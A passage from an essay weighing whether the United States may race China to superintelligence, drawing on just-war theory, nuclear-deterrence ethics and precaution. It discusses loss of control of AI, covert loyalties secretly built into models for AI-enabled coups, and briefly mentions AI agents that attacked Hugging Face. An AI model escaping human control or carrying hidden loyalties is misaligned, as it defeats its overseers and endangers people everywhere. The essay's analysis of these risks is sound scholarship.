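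The steps are not independent, so an official who estimates each one separately will probably get the answer wrong. Most people asked whether China would subjugate other countries picture today's China, which would risk sanctions and perhaps nuclear war if it tried. China would have much less to fear if it had a decisive advantage. When asked whether its rule would last, people think of past empires, which had no superintelligence to help them hold on to power. If allowing for this raises the last two chances to 80 and 90 per cent, the chance of lasting domination is 20 per cent.

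But making one step more likely can make another less likely. A lead is most likely to be decisive if AI improves too fast for rivals to copy it, and Katzke and Futerman argue that such speed would leave little time to make it safe. If that lowered the chance of keeping control to 30 per cent, the chance of lasting domination would fall back to 9 per cent, and the chance of losing control would rise to 28 per cent.

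The earlier break-even calculation counted loss of control separately, so d, the chance that a victorious China would dominate, must exclude cases in which control is lost. On these three sets of figures, d is between 10 and 23 per cent. If a defeat without domination is still worth 80, the United States would need to be at least 65 to 70 per cent sure that China was a committed racer before it raced.

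### Would a lead be decisive?

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei imagines powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thinks that if one country's military owned it and nobody else had anything similar, other countries would be as helpless as mice fighting humans.

Amodei doubts that nuclear weapons would protect other countries. AI might find nuclear-armed submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. A country might also take over others gradually through surveillance and propaganda, so that no single moment clearly called for a nuclear response. Amodei accepts that countries could develop defences against drones and cyberattacks, but only if they had AI about as strong as the leader's. They might be unable to catch up if the leader's AI kept designing better successors and the lead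 kept growing.

Aschenbrenner adds an economic route in *the free world must prevail*, a chapter of "Situational Awareness". He expects new weapons of mass destruction and hacking that could cripple an enemy's forces, but also robot factories and economic growth of tens of per cent a year. After a decade, an economy growing by 30 per cent a year would be nearly fourteen times as large, while one growing by 5 per cent would be 1.6 times as large. The richer country could then outbuild its rival. But this would take years, during which the rival could copy the technology.

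Bauschard asks what China would lead in, since one country can have the best model on mathematical tests while another has better cyber defences, more robots or more factories. He thinks a lead matters only if it lets one side do something to the other that the other can't counter, and do it reliably, on a large scale and for long enough. A higher place on a leaderboard wouldn't count, but a Chinese ability to break into American weapons systems that Americans could neither detect nor repair would.

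In an interview for Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra put the current American lead in AI at six to nine months and said that having superior cyber capabilities for that long "really matters". A December 2026 estimate in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* is six to seven months. But the United States plainly can't impose its will on China, so a lead of this size isn't decisive with today's AI. People who believe AI could give a country a decisive advantage can reply that the same lead would be decisive once AI was improving itself.

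ChinaTalk also estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work closely. It compares China to a cyclist riding in another's slipstream, who can keep up with less effort but has to face the wind to overtake. If the comparison is right, China's success in keeping up is weak evidence that it could get ahead.

Bauschard also points out that AI-driven drones need minerals, factories, energy, engineers and supply lines as well as a good model. This makes a sudden victory through software less likely, but it isn't entirely reassuring for Americans, because China makes most of the world's civilian drones. If factories decide the outcome, China might need little or no lead in AI.

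A much stronger country doesn't always get to impose its will, either. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, cites Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States failed to get the governments it wanted despite being far stronger than its opponents. He also mentions North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have Stone Age technology and have driven off outsiders who tried to make contact.

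As Mateusz says, these cases concern what a country can do without causing morally unacceptable harm. India could quickly conquer North Sentinel if it were willing to kill the islanders. A ruthless government would accept harm that stopped the Americans, and tireless machines that watched everyone could succeed where American soldiers failed. Mateusz's examples therefore cast more doubt on an American plan to spread democracy by force than on a dictatorship's ability to subdue a country.

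### Would China subjugate other peoples?

The evidence that frightens people most is the Chinese government's treatment of its own citizens. Since 2017 it has detained Uyghurs and other Muslims in camps in Xinjiang, a million or more by many estimates. Police there use cameras, checkpoints, phone searches and software that picks out people to investigate. In 2022 the United Nations human rights office concluded that the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity.

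China promised in a 1984 treaty with Britain to leave Hong Kong's way of life unchanged until 2047. In 2020 it imposed a national security law there, and the authorities have since jailed opposition politicians and forced the newspaper Apple Daily to close. Britain considers the law a breach of the treaty, which China denies.

Amodei puts the Chinese Communist Party first on his list of those who might misuse AI to seize power, because it combines strong AI, autocracy and a high-tech surveillance state. In a May 2026 policy paper, Anthropic similarly called the Party the regime most able to use advanced AI "to cement authoritarianism". The Party's conduct in Xinjiang and Hong Kong shows how it treats people who resist it when it has the power to stop them. Because of Hong Kong, foreigners also have reason to doubt Chinese promises about superintelligence.

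But repression at home is weaker evidence that a government wants to rule people abroad. A government that is authoritarian toward its own population may or may not want to rule others. Amodei himself writes that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of the Party's AI.

China has been more restrained abroad than at home. It last fought a full-scale war in 1979, when it invaded Vietnam. It has one acknowledged overseas military base, in Djibouti, while the United States has hundreds. It spends about 1.7 per cent of its national income on its armed forces, half the American share, and promises never to use nuclear weapons first. Chinese governments have also shown less interest than American or Soviet ones in spreading their political system.

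Taiwan is the main exception. China claims the island and has never ruled out taking it by force, against the wishes of most people who live there. Chinese leaders see taking Taiwan as finishing their civil war, so the threat, though serious for the Taiwanese, may be weak evidence of China's plans for countries like Brazil or France.

A state's restraint also proves little if it lacked the power to do more, as Mearsheimer said of China's conduct up to 2010. A European in 1895 might have thought the United States harmless because it was far away and had a small army. Three years later, the United States took the Philippines and Puerto Rico from Spain. If rich and powerful countries generally become aggressive, China's record is no reason to expect it to be an exception. But this theory applies to powerful countries in general, so it is also a reason to be uneasy about an American victory.

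"China wins" could mean that China controls or overthrows foreign governments, that it becomes so rich and admired that other countries copy its political system, or that its own regime becomes impossible to overthrow. The argument for racing depends on the first meaning, but many warnings are about the other two. Andreessen's fear that China would spread its use of AI across the world, for example, is about prestige.

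An American victory might not prevent a permanent dictatorship inside China. Amodei concedes that if several powers had equally strong AI, each could still repress its own population, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. To prevent that, the United States would have to weaken or overthrow the Chinese government as well as win the race. Amodei wants democracies to use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". A Chinese official who read this could reasonably conclude that the Party needed superintelligence to survive.

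### Would it last, and what would it be like?

Dictators have always depended on soldiers, police and officials who might disobey. Amodei thinks this has limited how cruel dictators can be, because people often balk at inhumane orders. Aschenbrenner also claims that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent, because robots would replace the soldiers who might mutiny and AI would find dissenters before they could organise.

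This is plausible for rebellion, but dictatorships also fall when a ruler dies and his heirs quarrel, or when a rival power defeats them. A decisive advantage would remove the foreign threat but not the disputes over succession, unless the AI also settled who came next. The official in the example gave a 60 per cent chance that the subjection would last. Anyone who wants to put it near 100 needs to explain how the dictatorship would survive the deaths of its leaders.

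Life under such a regime could be better than life under the Party today. A government that nobody could overthrow would have less to fear from a protest or a rude joke. It might use small drones to stop violent rebels and otherwise leave people alone, and superintelligence could make its subjects rich and healthy. But secure dictatorships have rarely allowed people more freedom, and freedom of speech is worth less to people who can't change anything by speaking.

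Someone who judges the future by people's average welfare might therefore score Chinese domination well above the 30 in the worked example, which would raise the break-even. But it might still seem a disaster to someone who thinks in terms of millions of years, because it could stop moral progress. People have changed their minds about slavery, the rights of women and the treatment of animals partly because they could argue in public. If one party settled moral questions for good, its mistakes about how to treat animals or artificial minds, for example, might last as long as its rule, even if most people lived comfortably.

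### Compared with an American victory

If the race gives its winner a decisive strategic advantage, the United States will hold that power if China loses. The choice is then between a Chinese victory and an American one, not between a Chinese victory and the free world as it is now. Mateusz identifies a premise that advocates of racing seldom defend, which is that it would be good for the United States to gain such an advantage.

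Someone forced to choose whether the American or the Chinese government should hold unlimited power would have good reason to pick the American one. Americans can vote their leaders out, sue them and criticise them in newspapers, and these freedoms give a country some chance of correcting its mistakes. Public debate about the dangers of AI is also freer in the United States than in China.

Not everyone would prefer an American victory to a Chinese one. The United States has fought many more wars abroad than China has since 1979, and the foreigners its policies affect can't vote in its elections. An Iraqi who remembers the 2003 invasion and a Taiwanese person may rank the two countries differently, each with reasons.

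A decisive advantage could also weaken the institutions that make an American victory preferable. A leader who commands the army still needs thousands of soldiers and officials to go along with a seizure of power, unless AI can do their jobs. The reasoning that makes a Chinese dictatorship look permanent therefore applies to the United States too. An American president would start from a much weaker position than a Chinese leader, who already rules without elections, but AI would remove one of the main obstacles to dictatorship.

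Amodei ranks democracies with advanced AI as the second most worrying group, after the Chinese Communist Party. He fears that a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation, and he notes that some safeguards against this are already eroding in some democracies. The law may not prevent other abuses either. He thinks the American government could probably record every conversation in public places without violating the Constitution, and that AI could use the recordings to infer each citizen's loyalties.

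In 2025 the research organisation Forethought published a report on such seizures of power, which it called AI-enabled coups. It warned that leaders could replace people with AI systems loyal to them alone, and that someone could secretly build such loyalty into systems that others trusted. A race would make secret loyalties harder to detect. Finding a hidden instruction in a large model takes time and outside inspectors, and a government in a hurry would be reluctant to allow either. It would also want secrecy to protect its lead, which would reduce the number of people who might notice the problem.

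The person who seized power need not be a politician. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that Altman named two major risks from AI: loss of control and too much power in the hands of one person or company. Amodei also lists AI companies among those that might seize power, though he thinks they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure.

Amodei would arm democracies but limit what they may do. He would ban domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda, and have other branches of government help oversee autonomous weapons. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* doubts that his own company can avoid the danger, noting that Anthropic had a defence contract worth up to $200 million and supplied its model Claude through Palantir, whose software American immigration officers use to track down migrants. These deals don't break Amodei's rules,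 but they show how easily a tool supplied against foreign enemies can also strengthen the state at home.

The worked example's score of 100 for an American victory leaves all this out. If one American victory in ten ended with a small group seizing power, and this was as bad for Americans as Chinese domination, an American victory would be worth 93 and the break-even would rise from 55 to 60 per cent. At one in four, the break-even would be 67 per cent. These figures are invented, like the others, but anyone who assigns a probability to Chinese domination should also assign one to an American dictatorship.

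### If nobody keeps control

Everything so far assumes that the winner can control the AI it has built. If it can't, the winner's values make almost no difference, because they won't determine what the AI does. Beall (2025) told Congress that a race for superintelligence "cannot be won – only survived", although he also wanted America to beat China commercially and militarily. Winning an ordinary arms race at least leaves a country stronger than its rival, but the physicist Max Tegmark calls this one a suicide race, because both countries would be ruined as soon as either built superintelligence.

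The scores from the worked example show how much depends on this. If both countries are equally careful and r is the risk that the winner loses control, the difference between winning and losing is

(1 − r) × (value of an American victory − value of a Chinese victory).

If an American victory is worth 100 points and Chinese domination 30, the difference in expected value is 59.5 points when r, the probability of losing control of superintelligence, is 15 per cent, but only 7 when r is 90 per cent. Someone who expects to lose control therefore has little reason to care who builds it, however much they dislike the Party, while someone who thinks control is nearly certain has strong reason to care.

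People who argue for racing often assume both that AI will be powerful enough to defeat armies and that it will stay obedient. Bauschard finds this in Amodei's September essay, which warns that AI could escape human control but treats it as an obedient tool of the Chinese state when discussing China. Bauschard asks why, if AI could make factories, alliances and armies irrelevant, anyone should assume that the United States would still control it. Amodei could reply that he worries about both Chinese domination and loss of control because both are possible. But he can't give both fears full weight in the same calculation, because China doesn't dominate anyone in the cases where it loses control of its AI.

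Which country wins would still matter if one were more careful than the other, and Amodei claims that American companies are more careful. The West does produce more research on controlling AI. A narrow Chinese lead would also probably mean a close race in which both countries cut corners, whereas the current American lead gives the United States some room to slow down.

The Party has its own strong motive to keep AI under control, since it tolerates no rival for power. TVN24's *Chiny wbrew trendowi. "Sianie strachu"* reports that Xi said in July 2026 that AI should always remain under human control. A government that already monitors its companies closely might also find it easier to stop a dangerous project. But officials in authoritarian states often hide bad news from their superiors, as they did at Chernobyl. A Chinese engineer who noticed a problem could warn the Party privately but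 would risk punishment for warning the public.

The American record doesn't settle the question in Amodei's favour either. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were American, and Amodei admits that similar but less severe incidents have happened at his own company. If the risk of losing control were 15 per cent under an American winner and 25 per cent under a Chinese one, the 10-point difference would be a reason to prefer an American victory, even for someone who thought the two governments equally good. But racing might raise the American risk by 10 points, which would remove that reason.

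## What do the ethics of self-defence and deterrence say about an uncertain threat?

Even if a Chinese victory would be terrible, that alone does not justify the United States in endangering other people to prevent one that might never come. Lawyers and philosophers have argued for centuries about what a state may do against an uncertain threat, mostly with war in mind and, since 1945, often nuclear weapons.

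### Striking first

A pre-emptive attack forestalls an imminent enemy attack, while a preventive attack forestalls one that may come later. Buchanan and Keohane (2004), in *The Preventive Use of Force*, define prevention as military action against harm that is "neither presently occurring nor imminent". They add that people usually call an attack imminent once missiles are in the air, or once an enemy has mobilised its forces with apparently aggressive intent. On the usual reading of international law, a state may use preventive force only if the United Nations Security Council authorises it.

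Governments sometimes call preventive action pre-emptive, which makes it sound more like self-defence. Shue (2005) finds this in the American National Security Strategy of 2002, which prepared the way for the invasion of Iraq. Racing against China would also be preventive, because nobody has built a superintelligence, so China cannot be about to attack with one.

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Michael Walzer rejects preventive war but allows a state to strike first, before an attack is imminent, if it faces a "sufficient threat". Such a threat requires a manifest intent to injure, active preparation that makes the intent dangerous, and a situation in which doing anything other than fighting greatly increases the risk.

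Walzer's main example is the Six Day War. In May 1967 Egypt massed troops in the Sinai, expelled the United Nations force there and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. President Nasser announced that if war came, Egypt's goal would be to destroy Israel. Egypt could keep its regular soldiers on the border indefinitely, but Israel relied on reservists and could not keep them in uniform for long. Israel attacked on 5 June. Walzer thinks Egypt probably did not mean to start the war, but he still calls the Israeli strike a clear case of legitimate anticipation.

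China does not fit this pattern well. Walzer says the "boastful ranting" of political leaders is not a threat in itself, and no Chinese leader has announced a goal like Nasser's for the United States or Europe. China has openly threatened Taiwan, but that shows only an intent to take Taiwan. Walzer also does not count the military preparations of an ordinary arms race as a threat, unless they break a limit the two sides have agreed on. China and the United States have not agreed on any limit for AI. If they did, a secret Chinese training run would be much better evidence of hostile intent. An American who wants a clear right to respond to Chinese racing therefore has a reason to want an agreement first.

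The danger of waiting gives advocates of racing a stronger argument. Buchanan and Keohane note that Britain and France had better reason to fear Germany in 1939 than in 1936, but that stopping Germany required greater sacrifice by then. If a lead in superintelligence were decisive, waiting too long could make it impossible to stop China at all. China's leaders might also start wanting to dominate others only after they had won. Walzer's test depends on an enemy revealing its intentions while others can still act, which might not happen with superintelligence. But the same would be true of any country close to superintelligence, including an American ally, so this argument gives no reason to fear China in particular.

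The American case better fits an older standard from the eighteenth-century Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel, who looked for past signs of ambition, growth in power and a refusal to give guarantees for the future. An American official could cite Hong Kong, the Chinese AI industry and China's rejection of calls to slow down. Walzer thinks this standard is too loose, because it would let a state kill soldiers who "may or may not represent a distant danger". He also denies that fear alone gives a state any rights. In his view, Israel's fear counted because Israel was in real danger and Nasser intended to put it there.

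### A licence for every state

Luban (2004) argues in *Preventive War* that if every state had a general licence for preventive war, wars would become frequent and routine, because almost every state has a rival that might become dangerous one day. He judges a rule by what happens when states in general follow it, even if a particular preventive war might do good.

He would accept a narrower rule that allows preventive war, under certain conditions, against serious threats from rogue states. The rule excludes threats to a country's interest in a higher standard of living and threats whose gravity does not depend on what the other state does intentionally.

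A general licence to race would spread in the same way, because each state that used it would give its rivals grounds to use it too. Luban's narrower rule would exclude commercial reasons for beating China. It might also exclude the fear that China will accidentally lose control of its AI, though a government that knowingly neglected safety would have chosen that risk. The fear of domination could qualify if China were a rogue state. Its treatment of Xinjiang and Hong Kong supports that description, but China has not fought a full-scale war since 1979, so it is not an obvious example.

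The philosopher Randall Dipert disputes the claim that a general licence would mean more wars. It might not, in part because states would be more careful about arming if they knew their rivals could lawfully attack them for it. A licence to race could restrain China in this way only if the United States held back whenever China did, because China would gain nothing by being careful if the United States intended to race anyway.

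Dipert also argues that the morality of striking first depends on how well a state can justify its belief in the threat. Imminence would then matter mainly because a state can be surer of an attack that is about to happen. Buchanan and Keohane want other countries to check such beliefs. Under their scheme, a state wanting to use preventive force would present its evidence to the Security Council, make a contract with a diverse group of states and accept an impartial review afterwards. It would face penalties if the review found its claims inaccurate or its force disproportionate. States that had wrongly opposed the action would also face penalties. If the Security Council blocked the proposal, the state could take it to a coalition of democracies with its own review system.

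The first half of this scheme would suit AI. Washington could show other governments its evidence that China is a committed racer and would use victory to dominate them. China would use its veto in the Security Council, but the democracies could still ask, for example, why a plan to put AI into factories and hospitals shows a wish to rule other countries. Holding opponents to account also seems fair, since people who advise restraint can be disastrously wrong.

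A review after the race would be much less useful. Buchanan and Keohane recognise that a strong state might refuse to pay a penalty, and suggest that it deposit assets with a neutral party beforehand, as the 1981 settlement of the Iran hostage crisis required. But if an AI race ended in extinction, nobody would be left to conduct a review. If it gave the United States a decisive strategic advantage, nobody could make the country accept the verdict, and losing a deposit would matter little to it because it could take whatever it wanted.

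### Risks to people who threaten nobody

The comparison with war is in one way unfair to advocates of racing, because a first strike kills people and a race in itself does not. Walzer prefers measures short of war whenever they would work nearly as well. If racing cost only money, a state could reasonably race on fairly weak evidence of a threat, just as it could fortify a border that its neighbour might never cross.

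But racing also endangers people who threaten nobody. Soldiers who die in a first strike at least belong to the force that poses the threat, whereas an AI that escaped human control could kill people everywhere. In *Immoral Risks*, Douglas Lackey (1985) made a similar objection to nuclear deterrence. By his count, the five countries that practised it had 33 per cent of the world's population. Smoke from a nuclear war might block enough sunlight to kill huge numbers of people in the other countries.

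Lackey draws on the legal scholar George Fletcher, who argued that imposing a risk on people is fair when they impose a similar risk in return, as drivers roughly do to one another. A country without nuclear weapons cannot endanger the nuclear powers as they endanger it, and Lackey adds that the nuclear powers work hard to keep things that way. The United States and China have about a fifth of the world's people, so most of the people an AI race would endanger live in other countries. Kenya, for example, has no superintelligence project that could endanger Americans in return.

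A small risk to everyone can be as bad as a large number of certain deaths. Lackey imagines a dictator who makes a group of 100 people choose between the execution of one member, picked by lot, and a 1 per cent chance that all 100 die. Each person has a 1 per cent chance of dying either way, so a self-interested member has little reason to prefer one option to the other. In the earlier worked example, American racing against a committed racer raised the risk of extinction by 5 percentage points. By Lackey's reasoning, that is like killing about 400 million people chosen at random, more than 300 million of whom live outside the United States and China.

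Some of these people, including many in Taiwan or Japan, might think the extra danger worthwhile, because racing cut the chance of Chinese domination by 47.5 percentage points in the same example. But a surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient without asking only because the patient cannot answer, and foreign governments can answer. The United States could not wait for everyone to agree, because a single refusal would stop it, and no government could permit air travel or coal power under that rule. It could still find out whether most of the people it claims to protect would accept the extra danger in return for that protection.

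Lackey rejects the claim that the United States made the world safer during the Cold War by not starting a preventive war against the Soviet Union. He compares this to a driver claiming credit for not driving drunk. The same objection could apply to an American official who might say that the country is showing restraint by racing China instead of bombing its data centres.

Racing therefore needs weaker evidence than war does if the danger it adds is tiny, but the evidence needed could rise quickly as the danger grows. A moderately well-founded fear might be enough if the added danger is one in a million. At 5 per cent, the expected death toll would exceed that of any war in history, and it would be odd to require less evidence than Walzer does for war.

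### Better red than dead?

Nuclear deterrence is the closest precedent for an AI race, because governments also risked the lives of people everywhere to stop a rival from dominating the world. McMahan (1986) observed in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations* that people who feared nuclear war more than the Soviets tended to oppose the weapons and play down the Soviet threat, while those who feared the Soviets more tended to support the weapons and say that people could survive a nuclear war. The same pattern appears in the American president who calls the danger of AI a hoax and in the critics who are sure that China is harmless.

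Opponents of nuclear weapons said "better red than dead", and supporters said "better dead than red". The philosopher Bertrand Russell agreed with each side at different times. According to Lackey's *Russell's contribution to the study of nuclear weapons policy*, Russell wrote in October 1945 that he would prefer atomic war to universal domination. The United States and the Soviet Union then developed hydrogen bombs, which meant that a nuclear war might kill everybody, and by the late 1950s Russell was campaigning for nuclear disarmament. The warning about Russian roulette that Rendall and colleagues quote uses "Better dead than Red" as its precedent.

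McMahan thinks the slogan leaves out most of the people who matter. Most Americans would probably have found life under Soviet rule worth living, as most people who lived under it did. Those who preferred death could still have chosen it, but a nuclear war would have given the others no choice. Many people in poor countries might have been no worse off in a world under Soviet domination. McMahan asks whether it was worse to be a dissident in communist Poland or in Iran under the Shah, an American ally. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *The Ethics of the Bomb* reported in 1990 that most students, when they thought about it, considered all-out nuclear war worse for most of the world than Soviet domination.

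Even people who agreed about this could disagree about policy, because nobody knew how likely either disaster was. They had to weigh a smaller chance of nuclear war under deterrence against a larger chance of domination, the lesser disaster, if one side disarmed.

Lackey tried to judge nuclear deterrence using only a ratio of probabilities. In 1982 he estimated that a nuclear war between two armed countries would kill at least fifteen times as many people as a Soviet nuclear attack on a disarmed America. If only the number of deaths matters, deterrence is better only if a two-sided war under deterrence is less than one-fifteenth as likely as a one-sided attack after disarmament. For example, if the chance of a one-sided attack were 15 per cent, the chance of a two-sided war would have to be below 1 per cent. Lackey did not believe the difference was that large, so he rejected deterrence.

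Gregory Kavka argued for the opposite conclusion. He thought expected value was of little help when nobody could supply the figures. Under another rule, maximin, people choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but this would rule out deterrence however unlikely nuclear war was. Kavka proposed that when both options might end in disaster and a state can judge only which is less likely to, it should choose that one. He thought Soviet domination after disarmament was more likely than nuclear war under deterrence, so he concluded that even a utilitarian could permit deterrence.

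Kavka's rule is reasonable only if the two disasters, nuclear war and Soviet domination, are roughly comparable. McMahan thinks they are not, because a nuclear war might prevent all future generations from existing, and he thinks their existence matters far more than their freedom from Soviet rule. He would accept a higher chance of domination in return for a lower chance of nuclear war, as long as the chance of domination did not rise by significantly more than the chance of war fell. He would accept a larger rise if war were even worse compared with domination.

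The figures from the worked example show what these principles imply for AI. The table gives the chance of each outcome if the United States races and if it holds back, where p is the probability that China is a committed racer.

| What the United States wants to avoid | Chance if it races | Chance if it holds back | It should race if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either disaster (Kavka's rule) | 57.5% | 100% of p | 57.5% |
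| Extinction only | 15% | 10% of p | No value of p |
| Domination only | 42.5% | 90% of p | 47% |

Someone who counts only lives, as Lackey does in his main comparison, would never race. Kavka and McMahan reach opposite conclusions about nuclear weapons, but their principles sometimes agree about racing. If p is 50 per cent, both favour restraint, because holding back lowers the chance of extinction from 15 to 5 per cent and raises the chance of domination only from 42.5 to 45 per cent. If p is 80 per cent, Kavka's rule favours racing. Holding back would then lower the chance of extinction by 7 percentage points and raise the chance of domination by 29.5, so McMahan's principle would favour restraint only if extinction is more than about four times as bad as domination.

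Kavka thought he could rank the two Cold War dangers without measuring them. Americans today cannot easily do that, because holding back is the riskier option only if p is above 57.5 per cent, and people disagree about p.

Domination by a state with superintelligence might never end, and this difference from the Cold War favours racing. Communist rule in eastern Europe ended in 1989, so people who had preferred it to nuclear war survived and eventually gained their freedom. If domination by a state with superintelligence would be permanent, the two disasters are closer in size and Kavka's rule is easier to defend.

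Racing also differs from nuclear deterrence in that it succeeds only when someone builds the dangerous system, and this counts heavily against it. A nuclear deterrent succeeds if nobody uses it. Walzer reluctantly accepted deterrence on this ground, writing that "We threaten to do evil in order not to do it" (quoted in Hendrickson's *In Defense of Realism*). Kavka's *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* likewise suggests that an intention to retaliate may seem evil and yet prevent serious crimes "without actually harming anyone". A state cannot justify racing this way. A threat to race if China did would be closer to nuclear deterrence.

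Defenders of nuclear weapons could also say that the weapons' destructive power made war less likely. Rendall (2007) notes that some people call this trade a Faustian bargain. Fear of losing control of AI could similarly discourage states from building superintelligence, but a government that has decided to race has already overcome that fear.

According to Sagan, in *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence*, the American Catholic bishops gave deterrence "strictly conditional acceptance" in the 1980s, as a temporary step towards disarmament. By the same standard, a government could race only while it was seriously looking for a way to stop. Bessent's dialogue with Beijing might be the beginning of one.

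The Cold War ended without a nuclear war, but this is weak evidence that deterrence was justified. In 1986 McMahan thought there was a significant probability of nuclear war within about 30 years. If that probability had been one in four, say, there would still have been a three in four chance of avoiding war. Lackey asks whether anyone honestly believes that superpower deterrence could continue for 10,000 years without a catastrophe.

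### An honest mistake

Suppose the United States races to build superintelligence and historians later discover that China was never trying to build it. Whether the United States acted wrongly depends partly on what "justified" means.

The facts justify a defensive act if the threat was real and the act was a necessary and proportionate response. The evidence justifies the act if someone who weighed that evidence carefully would have believed those conditions were met, even if there was no threat. If neither justifies the act, it is wrong, but an honest and understandable mistake can still excuse the person who made it.

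If a police officer shoots a man who is pointing a realistic toy gun at a crowd, the evidence probably justifies the shooting, but the facts do not, because nobody was in danger. If the man is holding a phone and the officer panics in the dark, neither the facts nor the evidence justifies the shooting, and the officer has at most an excuse. Some philosophers call an act justified only if the facts and the evidence both support it.

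Buchanan and Keohane distinguish between whether a threat was real and whether there was good reason to believe in it when they discuss Iraq. The American government said it invaded in 2003 to destroy weapons of mass destruction. They wrote that, nine months later, one could argue that the government had failed to show either that Iraq had the weapons or that there had been good reason to believe it did.

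If China was not racing and would not have raced otherwise, the facts could not justify an American race. That remains true even if a frightened China then started racing, because the American race would have created the threat it was meant to counter.

Whether the evidence could justify the race depends on how much evidence the government had and how hard it had looked for more. The physicists who began work on an atomic bomb in 1942 had good reason to fear a German one until the discoveries of late 1944. The public evidence about China in 2026 is weaker. It does not show that p is above 55 per cent, the point at which racing and restraint had equal expected value in the worked example, let alone above the 57.5 per cent that Kavka's rule requires. An official with secret evidence might have better grounds for racing, but the mistaken claims about Iraq also rested on secret evidence.

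On the public evidence, the United States would probably have at most an excuse if it raced and turned out to be wrong. A government that could easily have tested China's intentions, for example by proposing inspections that a frightened state could accept, would struggle to argue that its mistake was unavoidable. It would also lose much of its excuse if it had stirred up the fear itself. McMahan recalls that Senator Arthur Vandenberg advised President Truman to "scare the hell out of the country" to win support for his programme. Citizens who believed such warnings would have a good excuse, but officials who exaggerated them would not.

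An excuse also cannot help an official decide whether to race. Excusing an act presupposes that it was wrong, so the official cannot conclude that racing is permissible because people would forgive the mistake. Evidence can guide the decision, but only while it remains good, so a government that raced on good evidence would have to keep looking for signs that it was mistaken and stop if it found them.

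People harmed by a reasonable mistake still have a claim on whoever made it. The man with the toy gun had threatened nobody, and his family could fairly ask for compensation. Nobody could compensate the victims of an extinction, so a government should require better evidence before risking extinction than before risking a mistake it could put right.

### If fear justifies Washington, does it justify Beijing?

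McMahan points out that most arguments for nuclear deterrence work equally well for any country, because nothing in them is specific to the country that uses them. He describes a chain of fear in which the American and Soviet arsenals led China to build its own, China's arsenal encouraged India to develop nuclear weapons, and India's capability encouraged Pakistan to do the same.

China can make the American argument too. If a state may race when it reasonably fears that its rival will win and dominate it, then China may race if its fear is as reasonable as Washington's. Chinese officials can point to an American plan for "global dominance" in AI, and to the head of a leading American company who wants to undermine autocracies from the inside. The rule can consistently permit both sides to race, just as two boxers may both try to win. But it was meant to make states safer, and when both sides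 use it, each is in more danger than if neither had.

Advocates of racing can reply that the two countries would use victory differently. This is a good reply in principle. A robber and a police officer may be equally afraid of each other, but the robber's fear gives him no right to shoot. If China would enslave other peoples and the United States would leave them free, a rule could allow the United States to race while forbidding China from doing so.

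The reply needs more than the fact that one government is better than the other. In 1967 the Egyptians thought Israel's creation had been unjust, and it would follow from their view that Israel had no right to defend itself. Walzer rejects this because he thinks any political community has a right of self-defence "merely because it is there". His one exception is that a government that rules violently against the will of its own people may lose its right to resist even an invasion.

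An American could argue that the Communist Party has lost this right because of what it has done in Xinjiang and elsewhere. Even then, the 1.4 billion people in China would have their own claim not to be ruled by foreigners or put at risk of extinction, and so would everyone else the race endangered.

The reply also assumes that the United States would use victory well, which the danger of an American dictatorship makes less certain.

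The rule may also fail in practice because governments judge their own cases. Under a rule that only the better winner may race, Chinese officials could cite the number of foreign wars the United States has fought since 1979, decide that China would be the better winner, and race even if they were wrong. Luban judges a rule by what happens when states in general follow it, and this one would lead to much the same race as a rule that let everyone compete. The reply could still show that the United States was right to race and China was wrong to, and it might help a third country decide whose victory to hope for, but it would not make the race any less likely to end in a loss of control.

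### Precaution about both dangers

Under the precautionary principle, lack of proof is no reason to put off preventing a grave and irreversible outcome. Americans who admit they can't prove China would dominate the world, but say it is too dangerous to wait and find out, are applying this principle. Rendall and colleagues reason similarly about losing control of AI. They think even someone who considers that danger probably unfounded would be foolish to ignore it.

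Anyone who accepts either argument has to accept the other, unless the dangers differ in a relevant way. Domination and loss of control could both be permanent and affect everyone, and nobody can prove that either will happen. Someone could answer that domination is much more likely or much worse, but they would then have to defend a claim about probabilities or values, which an appeal to precaution is often meant to avoid. Critics of racing have the same obligation, and cannot demand precautions against loss of control while dismissing Chinese domination as too speculative to discuss.

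Being cautious about both dangers does not settle whether to race. Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, does not help because the worst outcome is the same either way. If the United States races, humanity may lose control of AI, and if it holds back, China may build superintelligence and lose control of it. A government still has to compare the chances of these outcomes, however uncertain they are.

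Precaution usually puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to introduce a new danger. For example, a factory that wants to release an untested chemical has to show that the chemical is safe. By the same reasoning, a country that starts a race to superintelligence bears a much heavier burden than one that joins a race already under way.

Precaution also favours measures that reduce one danger without increasing the other, because people can support them without agreeing on which danger is worse. Rendall and colleagues cite the United States' sharing of information with the Soviet Union during the Cold War about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorisation. This lowered the risk of an unauthorised launch without helping the Soviet Union dominate anyone.

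## If the rival is hostile, is racing the right response?

Even if American officials knew that China was a committed racer and would dominate other peoples if it won, racing would be justified only if it were better than every alternative. In the earlier worked example, racing would then be worth 55.25 points to the United States and holding back only 27. But those were the only two choices in the example, and holding back meant leaving China to build superintelligence alone. The United States could also slow down by less than its lead, withhold chips, threaten to sabotage a Chinese project or negotiate limits that it can check.

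### How much danger does a second racer add?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that a country has a good argument for racing if its rival will race anyway. Most of the danger exists whatever the country does, so joining the race adds only a little more, and it greatly lowers the chance that the rival will dominate the country. Even after reducing the payoff for racing to account for its dangers, they assign a country facing a racing rival a payoff of 1 for racing and 0 for holding back. They still decline to recommend racing in this case, partly because human extinction might be much worse than a rival's victory.

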